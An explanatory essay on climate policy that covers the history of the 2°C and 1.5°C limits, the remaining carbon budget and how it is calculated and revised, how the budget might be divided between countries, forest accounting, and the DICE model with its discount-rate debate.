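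The economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review for the British government doesn't justify the two-degree limit either. It put the benefits of strong action at 5 to 20 per cent of output a year and the costs at about 1 per cent. This is a good argument for acting, but Stern didn't show how costs and benefits change from one limit to the next, so nobody can derive the best limit from his numbers. The greenhouse gas concentration he recommended would also probably lead to considerably more than 2°C of warming.

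Jaeger and Jaeger prefer to see 2°C as a focal point, an idea they take from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose a dozen strangers from around the world are flown to Paris and will each get a million dollars if they all meet on Sunday at noon, but they can't talk to each other beforehand. Many of them would go to the Eiffel Tower, even if it isn't the best place to meet, because they would expect the others to think of it too. In the same way, 2°C stood out because 2 is a round number, most people understand temperature, and the argument about past climates had already drawn attention to it.

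This reading fits the history best, because it explains how the number survived while the reasons for it kept changing. It is also a much more modest claim than the other two. Jaeger and Jaeger concede that 3°C, or 2 degrees Fahrenheit, might have worked as well, and that governments may later move to another number. They thought 2°C was a much better focal point than 1.5°C, but within six years governments had adopted both.

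The comparison is also imperfect, because the strangers in Paris all want to meet, whereas a government may prefer that other countries cut their emissions while it carries on as before. Jaeger and Jaeger answer that an economy can settle into several stable states, some with high emissions and some with low, so a country can cut emissions first without becoming poorer. They cite a detailed study of Germany in support. If they are right, a shared goal can do much to bring about those cuts. Otherwise, a focal point gets governments to name the same number but gives them little reason to act on it.

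### Why the limit is a temperature

Knutti and colleagues conclude that global temperature is the best quantity to limit, whatever the right level is. They use four criteria. The quantity should be closely related to the harm people want to avoid. Scientists should be able to measure its present and past values well. They should also understand how humans have changed it and can control it, and it should be easy to explain.

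Temperature is a good indicator of harm. The link is complicated, but nobody disputes it at the global scale. Greenhouse gas concentration is a poorer indicator, because the temperature and its effects would keep changing for decades even if the concentration stayed constant. Sea level responds too slowly to indicate other kinds of harm, since it would keep rising for thousands of years after the temperature had stopped. Physicists might prefer the total heat that the planet absorbs, but more than 90 per cent of that heat goes into the oceans, and it has little to do with what happens on land.

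Some alternatives to a temperature target are ruled out because they are too hard to measure. Thermometer records of global temperature go back more than a century, while estimates of the heat in the oceans are very uncertain before the 2000s. Scientists can measure greenhouse gases well too, but the gases differ in their sources and lifetimes, so someone has to decide how to add them up. One way is to calculate their combined effect on the Earth's energy balance, but that figure comes from a model and nobody can measure it directly.

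Temperature qualifies as controllable because it rises nearly in proportion to total CO2 emissions. Concentration is arguably easier to control, since the amount of warming that a given concentration causes is uncertain.

In practice, temperature was probably chosen because it is simple to explain. Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann find it hard to imagine 195 countries negotiating over how many exajoules of heat the upper ocean may absorb. Every government could take a position on temperature.

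A limit could also refer directly to particular losses, such as the Greenland ice sheet or the harvest in one region. But the more local and specific the goal, the less certain the forecasts and the poorer the historical record. Governments would also have to combine many such goals before acting on them globally, and they would then argue about how much each should count.

Temperature also has weaknesses as a measure, because it doesn't capture the growing acidity of the oceans or the speed of warming. Knutti and colleagues think that a limit on the long-term rate of warming may deserve more attention than it has had. They also worry that 2°C sounds small to non-experts, although at that level some land areas would warm by as much as 5°C.

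### Whether 2°C is safe

Temperature can be a good quantity to limit without 2°C being the right level. Knutti and colleagues report that no scientific assessment had defended or recommended a particular target, or shown that 2°C is safe. The IPCC had found high risks above 2°C but left the choice of a limit to governments. Knutti and colleagues think individual scientists also kept quiet because discussions of targets often turn into ideological fights in which people try to discredit each other.

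Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann published their defence of the limit a few months later. They acknowledge that Schellnhuber had helped start the political process that led to it. They plot the temperatures at which large parts of the climate system might tip into a different state. Some might tip between 1.5 and 2°C, and part of the West Antarctic ice sheet may have tipped already. If warming exceeds 2°C, they expect the northern hemisphere eventually to lose all its ice sheets and glaciers. At 3 to 5°C, most of the systems they consider would suffer serious damage. They conclude that governments were right to aim for well below 2°C, and call that a "sensible, science-based climate target".

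This is a strong case against 3°C or more, but a weaker one for 2°C in particular. Each system on their chart has a wide range of possible tipping temperatures, and many of the ranges overlap. They say that 2°C "is not a safe bet". They also describe preserving the climate of the Holocene, roughly the last 12,000 years, as an early argument for the limit. But the council's calculation used the peak of the previous warm period, which was hotter than any time in the Holocene before modern warming.

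The two papers disagree more about what to call the 2°C limit than about the evidence. Both accept that risk rises steeply with warming and that some serious harm comes before 2°C. Knutti and colleagues call the limit a political compromise, which is the more accurate description because feasibility clearly influenced the choice. Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann also include feasibility in their case. They expect renewable energy to displace fossil fuels faster than most models project, though they describe this as "educated speculation".

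### How 1.5°C came in

The German council raised the main objection to 2°C in its original statement. It warned that its cap of 5 per cent was a global average, and that Bangladesh and the small island states would probably suffer far more. A limit that is tolerable on average could mean that people on low-lying islands lose their country.

The island states, which negotiate together as the Alliance of Small Island States, were already calling for a limit of 1.5°C before the Copenhagen conference. They didn't get it there, but the Cancún agreement left open the option of a tighter limit. The scientific review took place from 2013 to 2015 and brought government negotiators together with more than 70 climate experts.

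The review changed the meaning of the 2°C limit. The German council had called its limit a "guard rail", which suggests that warming is safe below it and dangerous above it. The review's final report, quoted by Knutti and colleagues, rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C is safe. It described 2°C instead as "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended", and added that less warming would be better. By then more than 100 countries supported a limit of 1.5°C.

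The difference between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming could matter to low-lying island states because it affects how far the sea rises. Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann cite projections in which 2°C of warming raises the sea by 2 to 3 metres by 2300, when it would still be rising twice as fast as today. If warming is held to 1.5°C, the rise might peak at around 1.5 metres, which they think most of these states would probably survive.

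The Paris conference adopted both 2°C and 1.5°C. Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann believe that rich and poor countries could agree only because the text included 1.5°C, which developing countries regarded as their own goal. Bargaining therefore mattered as much as evidence in getting 1.5°C into the agreement. The German council's calculation also gives 1.5°C if its margin is left out, but this appears to be a coincidence, since the case for 1.5°C rested on the harm expected between 1.5 and 2°C.

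Knutti and colleagues doubted that a 1.5°C limit would make much difference in the short run. Governments' pledges were nowhere near enough even for 2°C, and they needed to make much the same decisions next for either limit. Knutti and colleagues also thought the world was unlikely to meet the 1.5°C limit without first exceeding it, and noted that governments had never made clear whether their limits allowed this. In Paris, governments had already adopted the 1.5°C goal when they asked the IPCC to report by 2018 on how the world could still meet it.

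## The carbon budget

To tell governments how the world could still meet a 1.5°C limit, the IPCC's experts had to work out how much more CO2 people could emit. Warming is nearly proportional to total CO2 emissions, regardless of when they occur, so each temperature limit corresponds to a fixed total of CO2. Scientists call this total the carbon budget, and the part not yet emitted the remaining carbon budget.

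### Why warming follows total emissions

The proportionality is surprising because neither of the two steps from emissions to warming is proportional. Canadell, Monteiro and colleagues explain in *Global Carbon and other Biogeochemical Cycles and Feedbacks*, the IPCC's 2021 chapter on the carbon cycle, that the two steps deviate from proportionality in opposite directions. As emissions accumulate, the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, so more of it stays in the air. But each extra part per million of CO2 traps less heat than the one before. Going from 280 to 560 parts per million has about the same effect as going from 560 to 1,120. A tonne emitted late therefore adds more CO2 to the air than a tonne emitted early, but that CO2 has less effect, so both tonnes cause about the same amount of warming.

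The timing of emissions matters little because of the oceans. After a large pulse of CO2, the temperature rises for about ten years and then stays roughly level. The oceans keep absorbing CO2, which reduces warming, but they also absorb less heat as their deeper water warms, which leaves more heat at the surface. The same mixing of surface and deep water carries both CO2 and heat downwards, so the two effects proceed at a similar pace and largely cancel out.

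The warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted is called the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE. Canadell and colleagues derive it from the share of emissions that stays in the air and the warming reached by the time CO2 has doubled. A reader can roughly repeat the calculation. Doubling CO2 from its pre-industrial level adds 280 parts per million, or about 2,180 billion tonnes, to the air. Because some 53 per cent of emissions stay there, doubling requires emissions of about 4,100 billion tonnes. The world has warmed by about 1.8°C when the doubling is reached. Dividing 1.8 by 4.1 gives 0.44°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

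Many papers count tonnes of carbon instead of tonnes of CO2. One tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so the same best estimate is 1.65°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. In 1995, the German council's gradual schedule allowed 802 billion tonnes of carbon over two centuries. At today's estimate of the TCRE, that would warm the world by 1.3°C, the same further warming the council meant to allow, although it left out the other greenhouse gases.

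Canadell and colleagues have high confidence that the ratio stays constant until people have emitted about 5,500 billion tonnes of CO2 in total. That is more than twice the 2,390 billion tonnes emitted from 1850 to 2019, so the limits governments are discussing fall well within that range.

### Three papers from 2009

Three groups of researchers published evidence for the proportionality in 2009. In *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*, Damon Matthews and colleagues used models that join the climate and the carbon cycle. They found that a tonne of CO2 causes the same warming whatever the concentration already is, and that the warming lasts for decades to centuries. They also found that the total people can emit before the climate stabilises doesn't depend on when they emit it. These results imply a single ratio of warming to total emissions, which they estimated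 at 0.27 to 0.57°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. Myles Allen and colleagues used a simple model instead and estimated an overlapping range, 0.38 to 0.68°C.

In *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C*, Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues (2009) worked out what this meant for the 2°C limit, which more than 100 countries had by then adopted. They took nearly 1,000 emission scenarios, some with early, moderate cuts and others with a late peak and a steep fall. They ran each scenario through a simple climate model 600 times, each time with different values for 82 uncertain quantities, such as the climate's sensitivity to CO2. They chose values that fitted past measurements of air temperature and ocean heat. They then estimated each scenario's probability of passing 2°C as the share of its runs that did.

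Total CO2 emissions between 2000 and 2049 predicted the probability of passing 2°C well, even across scenarios with very different emissions paths. Emissions in 2020 alone were a much poorer predictor. With a total of 1,000 billion tonnes, the probability was 25 per cent, and with 1,440 billion tonnes it was 50 per cent. These probabilities depended heavily on the estimate of climate sensitivity. When Meinshausen and colleagues substituted other published estimates, the 25 per cent became anything from 10 to 42 per cent.

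They also compared the budget with the coal, oil and gas that companies could then extract profitably. Burning all of it would release about 2,800 billion tonnes of CO2, far more than either total allows. If emissions stayed at their recent level, the world would use up the 1,000 billion tonnes by 2027.

Allen's group had a larger budget. In its scenarios, people could emit between 1,550 and 1,950 billion tonnes over the same fifty years, with a most likely warming of 2°C. The group counted only the warming from CO2, while Meinshausen and colleagues included the other gases, which probably explains much of the difference.

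### Why emissions have to reach net zero

If warming follows the total amount of CO2 emitted, it stops only when the total stops growing. Halving emissions would halve the rate at which CO2 warms the world, but wouldn't stop the warming. People can still emit some CO2 if they remove an equal amount from the air, which is why the goal is *net* zero. Canadell and colleagues point out that emissions must reach net zero whether governments want to stop warming at 1.5°C, 2°C or some other level. A higher limit allows more emissions before then.

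Net zero is stricter than the 1992 treaty's goal of a stable concentration. People could hold the concentration steady while emitting as much CO2 as the oceans and the land absorb. The temperature would then keep rising for a long time, because the oceans are slow to warm. With net-zero emissions, the concentration falls, which roughly offsets the delayed warming.

Emissions of some pollutants don't have to reach zero. Methane doesn't last long in the air, so the warming it causes depends mainly on how much people emit each year. That warming stays roughly steady if methane emissions do, unlike the warming from CO2, which grows even when emissions are steady.

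The temperature may still drift after CO2 emissions stop. In models, the change over the following half-century averages about zero, with a likely range of ±0.19°C. That uncertainty is large when so little warming remains before the 1.5°C limit.

### The five parts of the remaining budget

The remaining carbon budget is the largest amount of CO2, net of removals, that people can emit from a stated date while keeping warming to a given level with a given probability. Since its 2018 report on 1.5°C, the IPCC has calculated it from five parts. Forster and colleagues use the same method in their annual update, and these are their values from June 2026:

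| Part | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Warming so far | Human-caused warming, averaged over 2016–2025 | 1.24°C |
| TCRE | Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 | 0.45°C |
| Warming still to come | Further warming from past CO2 after emissions stop | 0°C |
| Other gases and aerosols | The warming they will add by the time CO2 emissions reach net zero | 0.10°C |
| Missing feedbacks | Effects that the other parts leave out, such as CO2 from thawing permafrost | 7 billion tonnes |

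Other pollutants add warming in this calculation, even though it assumes sharp cuts in them. Aerosols, tiny particles that come largely from burning coal and oil, cool the world by reflecting sunlight, so burning less fossil fuel removes some of that cooling. Forster and colleagues estimate that warming from greenhouse gases alone averaged more than 1.5°C in 2016–2025, and that other human influences, mainly aerosols, offset part of it.

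The five parts combine as follows:

remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − warming still to come − warming from other gases and aerosols) ÷ TCRE − missing feedbacks − CO2 emitted since the starting point

The last term corrects for the date of the warming estimate. The warming so far is an average over ten years, so it describes the middle of that decade, and the calculation must subtract what people have emitted since then.

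For 1.5°C, the warming left for CO2 is 1.5 − 1.24 − 0 − 0.10, or 0.16°C. Dividing this by 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes gives about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the start of 2021. Subtracting the 213 billion tonnes people emitted between then and the end of 2025, and another 7 billion for the missing feedbacks, leaves about 140 billion tonnes from the start of 2026.

Forster and colleagues published 130, not 140, because of rounding. Without rounding the 360, the calculation gives 136. The temperatures are also rounded to the nearest hundredth of a degree, and each hundredth changes the result by 22 billion tonnes. If the warming so far were 1.243°C instead of 1.24°C, for example, the result would be 129. Forster and colleagues then round their final result to the nearest 10.

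The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025. At that rate, 130 billion tonnes would last a little more than three years, until early 2029. If warming continued at its current pace, it would reach 1.5°C around 2030. The two dates can differ because the budget allows for likely changes in other pollutants by the time CO2 emissions reach zero.

### How soft the number is

IGCC's *Summary of Key Findings* (2026), a short version of the same results for decision makers, puts the remaining budget at 130 billion tonnes and calls it "nearly exhausted". The line with this figure does not mention the 1.5°C limit or the 50 per cent chance of meeting it.

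The budget depends strongly on that chance. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) puts it at only 30 billion tonnes for an 83 per cent chance. A higher chance requires allowing for a climate that responds more strongly to CO2, which raises TCRE from 0.45 to about 0.63°C. Dividing 0.16 by 0.63 gives about 250 billion tonnes, and subtracting the same 220 leaves 30. At the 2025 rate of emissions, the world used this up by mid-September 2026.

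These percentages cover only the uncertainty in TCRE. For the 2021 report, Canadell and colleagues estimated how far other uncertainties could move the budget, which then stood at 500 billion tonnes. Uncertainty about past warming could shift it by 550 billion tonnes in either direction, uncertainty about the warming still to come by 420, and uncertainty about the climate's response to other pollutants by at least 220. They didn't combine these figures into one range, because the uncertainties aren't all independent and some of the variation comes from choices people will make. But they concluded there was a small probability that the 1.5°C budget was already zero.

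One of these choices is how much methane and other pollutants to assume people will emit. The 2026 estimate assumes that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane by about half, nitrous oxide by about a fifth and sulphur dioxide, the source of many cooling aerosols, by about four-fifths. Depending on how much the world cuts these pollutants, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, which is more than the 130 billion tonnes that remain. Slow progress on farming emissions and gas leaks could therefore use up the whole budget.

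When Forster and colleagues include more of the uncertainties, some budgets for a high probability of staying below a low temperature limit are negative. A negative budget means the world has already emitted enough CO2 to pass the limit, and could return below it only by removing more CO2 than it emits.

The estimate can also stay the same while emissions continue. It was 130 billion tonnes at the start of both 2025 and 2026, although people emitted 42 billion tonnes in between. Climate Change Tracker explains that human-caused warming had risen less than expected, partly because a new version of a temperature dataset slightly lowered the estimate of past warming. A year of emissions warms the world by only about 0.02°C, so a revision of that size is enough to offset its effect on the budget estimate. The likely range for human-caused warming over the last decade is 1.0 to 1.5°C, so the warming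 estimate could easily be revised again.

This makes the number of years left a poor basis for a precise deadline, even though campaigners have built countdown clocks on it and lawyers have used it in court. The case for cutting emissions still holds, because every extra tonne adds warming.

### How the estimate changed

The IPCC published its first carbon budgets in 2013. Its synthesis report the following year estimated that people could emit about 250 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2015 onwards and keep warming below 1.5°C. In 2017, the Norwegian climate publication Energi og Klima pointed out that this could hardly be right. At the emission rates of the time, the budget would run out by about 2022, but the world had warmed by about 1°C and nobody expected another half degree in so few years.

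The problem was the starting point. Researchers had run their models from pre-industrial times, noted total CO2 emissions when each model reached 1.5°C, and subtracted actual past emissions. The result was a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, so any error in how a model simulated the past also distorted the remaining budget. The average model was about 0.3°C warmer than the estimate from observations by the time its total emissions reached the actual 2015 level.

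Millar and colleagues avoided this in *Emission budgets and pathways consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 °C* (2017) by starting from 2015. They estimated that human-caused warming had reached 0.93°C, which left almost 0.6°C. They calculated that it would take up to 242 billion tonnes of carbon, or 887 billion tonnes of CO2, to cause that much further warming, more than three times the earlier figure. They concluded that limiting warming to 1.5°C was "not yet a geophysical impossibility", though it would require very deep and rapid cuts.

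Part of the 0.3°C gap came from comparing the models' temperatures after 2020 with an observed temperature for 2015, so some newspapers misread it when they reported that climate models had exaggerated global warming.

RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, welcomed the new starting point but raised more serious objections. Millar and colleagues had used a temperature record with a large gap in the Arctic, which has warmed much faster than the rest of the world. A more complete record put warming in 2015 about 0.17°C higher and cut the budget to 152 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 560 billion tonnes of CO2. They had also measured warming relative to 1861–1880, but some scientists prefer a baseline of 1400 to 1800, which would add another 0.2°C to past warming and leave almost no budget.

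The critics also objected that the headline figures counted emissions up to the moment when warming passed 1.5°C. This is not the same as a budget for staying below the limit, as Energi og Klima also noted. RealClimate argued that warming would continue after emissions stopped, because the oceans take time to warm and because closing coal plants removes cooling aerosols. Later evidence doesn't support the argument about the oceans, since models now show that the falling concentration of CO2 roughly cancels the delayed warming. The argument about aerosols is still correct, and the five-part method accounts for their effect by including a separate term for other pollutants.

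The IPCC adopted the recent starting point in its 2018 report and kept it in 2021. Canadell and colleagues estimate that this change alone raised the budget by 350 to 450 billion tonnes. A better treatment of the uncertainty in TCRE lowered it by about 100 billion. With all changes included, the 2021 budget for 1.5°C was 300 to 350 billion tonnes larger than the methods and evidence of 2013 would have given. Counted from the start of 2020, it was 500 billion tonnes for a 50 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and 400 billion for a 67 per cent chance.

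These figures can be used to judge the 2017 dispute. Millar and colleagues' largest budget kept two-thirds of their models below the limit, so the closest comparison is the IPCC's budget for a 67 per cent chance. The 2021 figure for that was 400 billion tonnes, and people emitted 210 billion tonnes from 2015 to 2019, which makes 610 billion counted from 2015. This is much more than the IPCC's earlier 250 billion, and Millar and colleagues were right that the old method had made the budget far too small. But it is closer to the 560 billion that RealClimate obtained from the more complete temperature record than to the 887 billion Millar and colleagues reported. The IPCC put human-caused warming around 2015 at 1.07°C, while Millar and colleagues had used 0.93°C.

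The 2018 and 2021 budgets were almost the same after allowing for the emissions in between, which makes them look more settled than they were. Rogelj, who worked on the estimates for both reports, explains in *A deep dive into the IPCC's updated carbon budget numbers* (2021) that the experts had reassessed every part. They had revised their estimates of the effects of dozens of gases, the sensitivity of the climate and the behaviour of the carbon cycle. Rogelj calls it "pure luck" that these revisions had no combined effect on the estimated warming from pollutants other than carbon dioxide.

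Between the 2021 report and the 2026 update, the budget for a 50 per cent chance fell from 500 to 130 billion tonnes. Emissions from 2020 to 2025 account for about 250 of the 370 billion tonnes lost, and changes in scientific estimates account for the rest, roughly a third. Most of that third, about 100 billion tonnes, comes from new models in which aerosols have a stronger cooling effect, so more cooling is lost as the air gets cleaner. Newer scenarios reduced the budget by about 10 billion tonnes, and higher estimates of recent warming reduced it by a few tens more.

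### Who may emit what is left

The formula gives one total for the whole world but no way to divide it among countries. Suppose the world consists of two countries. Country A has 20 per cent of the people and produces 60 per cent of the emissions, while country B has 80 per cent of the people and produces 40 per cent of the emissions. Together they emit 42 billion tonnes of CO2 a year and have 130 billion tonnes left to emit.

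They could give every person an equal share, or they could divide the budget in proportion to current emissions:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per year (billion tonnes) | 25.2 | 16.8 |
| Budget with equal shares per person | 26 | 104 |
| Years it lasts at current emissions | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Budget in proportion to current emissions | 78 | 52 |
| Years it lasts at current emissions | 3.1 | 3.1 |

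Country B can argue that nobody owns the atmosphere, so everyone has an equal claim to it and should get an equal share. Country A can reply that equal shares would force it to replace its power stations, cars and heating within a year, which is impossible. It would prefer to divide the budget in proportion to current emissions, which would give both countries the same time to adjust. But each person in country A would then get six times as much as each person in country B, only because people in country A already emit more.

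Country B could also count past emissions. People had emitted about 2,640 billion tonnes of CO2 by the end of 2025, so the total budget, past and future, is about 2,770 billion tonnes. Country A's equal share of that is 554 billion tonnes. If it had also produced 60 per cent of past emissions, it would already have emitted 1,584 billion tonnes. That would exceed its share by about 1,030 billion tonnes, almost eight times the remaining budget.

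All three divisions use the same climate science and the same global budget, and each allows the same warming if both countries keep to it. Choosing between them is a matter of fairness and bargaining power. A country that wants a lenient target can pick the division that suits it and still claim to be following the global budget. If every country does this, the shares add up to more than the budget. In the example, country A would take 78 billion tonnes and country B 104 billion, even without counting past emissions, for a total of 182 billion tonnes against a budget of 130 billion.

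### Two ways of counting forests

Even if countries agreed on their shares, they would still need to agree on how much each had emitted, and they count emissions from land differently from climate scientists. Forster and colleagues report that over the past decade, by the scientists' method, changes in land use released about 5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, mostly from clearing forests. According to governments' own inventories, land absorbed 3.8 billion tonnes a year. The gap is 8.9 billion tonnes after rounding, about a fifth of the world's yearly CO2 emissions.

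Most of the gap comes from a difference in definition. Trees grow faster when the air contains more CO2, so existing forests absorb some of what people emit. Scientists treat this extra absorption as a natural response of the land, but governments count it as their own CO2 removal if it happens on land they manage, which can include very large areas of forest.

Each method is consistent by itself, but mixing them counts some of the absorbed CO2 twice. The scientific budget already allows for the extra growth of forests, because it is calculated from TCRE, which depends on how much CO2 the land and the oceans absorb. Governments count that growth again if they take a share of this budget and then subtract the growth of their forests from their emissions. The world would then appear to emit about 33 billion tonnes of CO2 a year instead of 42, and the remaining 130 billion tonnes would appear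 to last almost four years instead of three.

The same problem affects net zero. If every government reported net-zero CO2 emissions and the gap were as large as it is now, people would still be adding 8.9 billion tonnes a year by the scientists' count, and the world would keep warming by about 0.04°C per decade. The gap would probably shrink as emissions fell, because the extra growth depends on rising CO2. But governments would have to go beyond net zero in their own accounts, or change the way they count their forests, to stop the warming.

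## Cost–benefit models and the discount rate

Governments can use a carbon budget to work out how much CO2 a given limit allows, but not whether the limit is worth its cost. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Climate change*, Nordhaus (2018) objects that targets such as 2°C ignore the cost of reaching them. He argues that meeting the 1.5°C limit would amount to "burning down the village to save it" if it meant deep cuts in living standards in poor countries, but that the world should of course do it if it turned out to be easy.

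His approach replaces the question "what is dangerous?" with "what warming is worth paying to avoid?" Under this approach, no temperature is off limits in itself, and the world should keep cutting emissions until the next cut would cost more than the harm it prevents. This requires comparing costs paid now with harm that comes decades or centuries later.

The best-known model for doing this is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which Nordhaus developed around 1990 and has revised several times. He has always made the code public, so other researchers have been able to run, criticise and change it.

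### Once round the loop

*Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the latest version, DICE-2023. The model represents the world as one economy with a single good and runs from 2020 in five-year steps. An earlier draft with the same title (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) lists most of the parameter values.

The loop starts with the world's output, Q:

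Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is capital (such as machines and buildings), L is population, and A is productivity. Ω is the share of output lost to climate damage, and Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions. People consume part of what remains and invest the rest in new capital.

Producing this output causes emissions, E:

E = (1 − μ) × (σ × Y + land emissions)

Y is output, σ is the CO2 released per dollar of output without climate policy, and μ is the share of emissions that policy prevents. At first, σ falls by about 1.5 per cent a year regardless of policy.

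The emissions add to the stock of CO2 in the air, M. The model splits this stock into four notional reservoirs that drain at different speeds, and all of them drain more slowly as total emissions grow. Nordhaus's earlier versions left out this slowdown. The CO2 then traps extra heat, F, in watts per square metre:

F = 3.93 × log₂(M ÷ M in 1765) + the effect of other gases

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of CO2 adds the same 3.93 watts. The temperature responds in two parts, one with a lag of about four years and the other with a lag of more than two centuries. If CO2 doubled and stayed there, the fast part would add about 1.7°C and the slow part would eventually add another 1.3°C.

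Warming since 1765, T, causes damage:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

At 3°C of warming the world loses 3.1 per cent of its output, and at 4.5°C it loses 7.0 per cent. Because damage rises with the square of the temperature, the first degree reduces output by about a third of one per cent and the third degree by 1.7 per cent. The warming that economic activity causes therefore reduces economic activity in turn.

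Governments can reduce the damage by cutting emissions, at a cost of

Λ = θ × μ^2.6

θ is the cost of preventing all emissions. It starts at 11 per cent of output in 2020 and falls to 2.7 per cent by 2100. The exponent makes the last cuts much more expensive than the first. In 2020, preventing half of all emissions would cost 1.8 per cent of output, and preventing the other half would cost a further 9.1 per cent.

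Finally, the model adds up human well-being over time:

W = sum over all periods of L × u(c) × discount factor, where u(c) = c^(1 − η) ÷ (1 − η)

Here c is average consumption per person, and u(c) is the well-being it brings. The parameter η, which Barrage and Nordhaus write as φ, determines how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. In the draft it is 1.5, so if consumption doubles, an extra dollar adds only about a third as much well-being. The discount factor gives less weight to later periods.

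*Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* (2018) identifies two quantities that the computer can vary: the share of output that people save and the share of emissions that they prevent. The computer searches for the schedule of both that maximizes W. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* explains that, in every period of that schedule, the cost of preventing one more tonne equals the discounted harm that tonne would cause. The calculation assumes perfect foresight, so savers and governments in the model already know what warming and clean technology will cost a century later.

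### The optimum in DICE-2023

Barrage and Nordhaus compare the best schedule with current policies and with a schedule that must also keep warming below 2°C:

| | Current policies | Cost–benefit optimum | 2°C limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming in 2100 | 3.6°C | 2.6°C | 2.0°C |
| Emissions prevented in 2050 | 10% | 39% | 55% |
| Damage in 2100, as a share of output | 4.4% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Gain over current policies, at present value | – | $120 trillion | $107 trillion |

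The optimal level of warming is still unsafe. By 2100 it causes an annual loss of 2.3 per cent of output, and on the burning embers diagram 2.6°C is well into the range where coral reefs and other unique systems face very high risk.

The last row of the table, which matters more than the first, shows that choosing the 2°C limit instead of the optimum costs about $12 trillion. That is 0.2 per cent of the value of all present and future consumption in the optimal case, $6,659 trillion. Barrage and Nordhaus explain that the "wealth hill" is flat near its top, so policies close to the optimum yield almost as much wealth. Someone who believes that the model omits serious risks could therefore treat the $12 trillion as a fairly cheap insurance premium. Staying on current policies costs ten times that amount.

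Imposing a strict 2°C limit in a cost–benefit model such as DICE is equivalent to assuming that damage rises very sharply above 2°C. A government that insists on the limit and an economist who rejects it may disagree only about how sharply damage rises.

To meet the 1.5°C limit, by contrast, the world would have to cut its emissions almost to zero within five years, which would mean a fall in output of around 75 per cent or an implausibly fast change of technology. Barrage and Nordhaus call this infeasible. Even their other results assume that every country takes part from 2025 and charges the same price for emissions, which makes the cuts cheaper than they would be in practice.

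### Where the discount rate comes from

Discounting converts a future amount of money into its value today. At 3 per cent, £103 in a year's time is worth £100 now, because someone who invested £100 at that rate would have £103 by then. The effect compounds each year, so a small change in the rate makes a large difference to the value today of money a century away.

The rate at which DICE discounts money follows from its welfare sum. An extra dollar in t years is worth less than an extra dollar today for two reasons. The first is that the model gives less weight to later well-being. If this weight falls at a yearly rate ρ (the pure rate of time preference), well-being in year t counts 1 ÷ (1 + ρ)^t as much as well-being today.

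The second reason is that people will probably be richer. If consumption per person grows at a rate of g a year, it will be (1 + g)^t times as high as today. Under the formula for u(c), an extra dollar then adds 1 ÷ (1 + g)^(ηt) as much well-being. Multiplying the two gives

value today of $1 in year t = 1 ÷ [(1 + ρ)^t × (1 + g)^(ηt)]

When the rates are only a few per cent, this is almost the same as discounting at a single yearly rate:

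r = ρ + ηg

This is the Ramsey rule, which the economist Frank Ramsey derived in 1928. With the draft's values of ρ = 1 per cent and η = 1.5, growth of about 2.3 per cent a year gives a discount rate of 4.5 per cent. If growth slows to 1.6 per cent, the rate falls to 3.4 per cent.

Stern's 2007 review used much lower values than Nordhaus did. The table's first row has Stern's values, and the last has values close to Nordhaus's older ones. The two middle rows change one part of the formula at a time.

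| ρ | η | g | r | Value today of $100 of harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $25 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $6.30 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $1.80 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $0.47 |

At Stern's rate, it is worth spending up to $25 today to prevent the harm, but at 5.5 per cent it is worth spending less than 50 cents. Raising only ρ, which sets how much less future people matter than present ones, reduces the $25 to $6.30, while raising η and g reduces it to $1.80. In this comparison, assumptions about how rich future people will be, and how much less a dollar will then matter, make more difference than impatience does, though the dispute is often presented as one about ρ.

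Quiggin (2006), in *Reviewing the Stern Review again*, complained that some commentators in the press had similarly mistaken Stern's 0.1 per cent for his discount rate on money. The 0.1 per cent rate applies only to well-being. Stern discounted money at 1.4 per cent because he expected people to get richer.

### Rates from markets or from ethics

Stern argued on ethical grounds that a person's date of birth is no reason to give their well-being less weight. His ρ of 0.1 per cent allows only for a small chance that humanity will not survive to experience the harm. At a ρ of 1.5 per cent, by contrast, the well-being of someone living a century from now counts 77 per cent less than that of someone alive today. With η = 1, a 1 per cent change in income has the same value for everyone, rich or poor, now or later.

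Nordhaus bases his discount rate on the return from other investments, because money spent on cutting emissions is not available for those investments, which would also benefit future people. Suppose a measure costs $10 today and prevents $100 of harm in 100 years. If other investments earn 5.5 per cent a year, the same $10 would grow to more than $2,100, enough for future people to pay for the damage and have $2,000 left over. Nordhaus's own benchmark is around 5 per cent, including an allowance for risk. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) quotes him as blaming Stern's unusual conclusions on "an extreme assumption about discounting".

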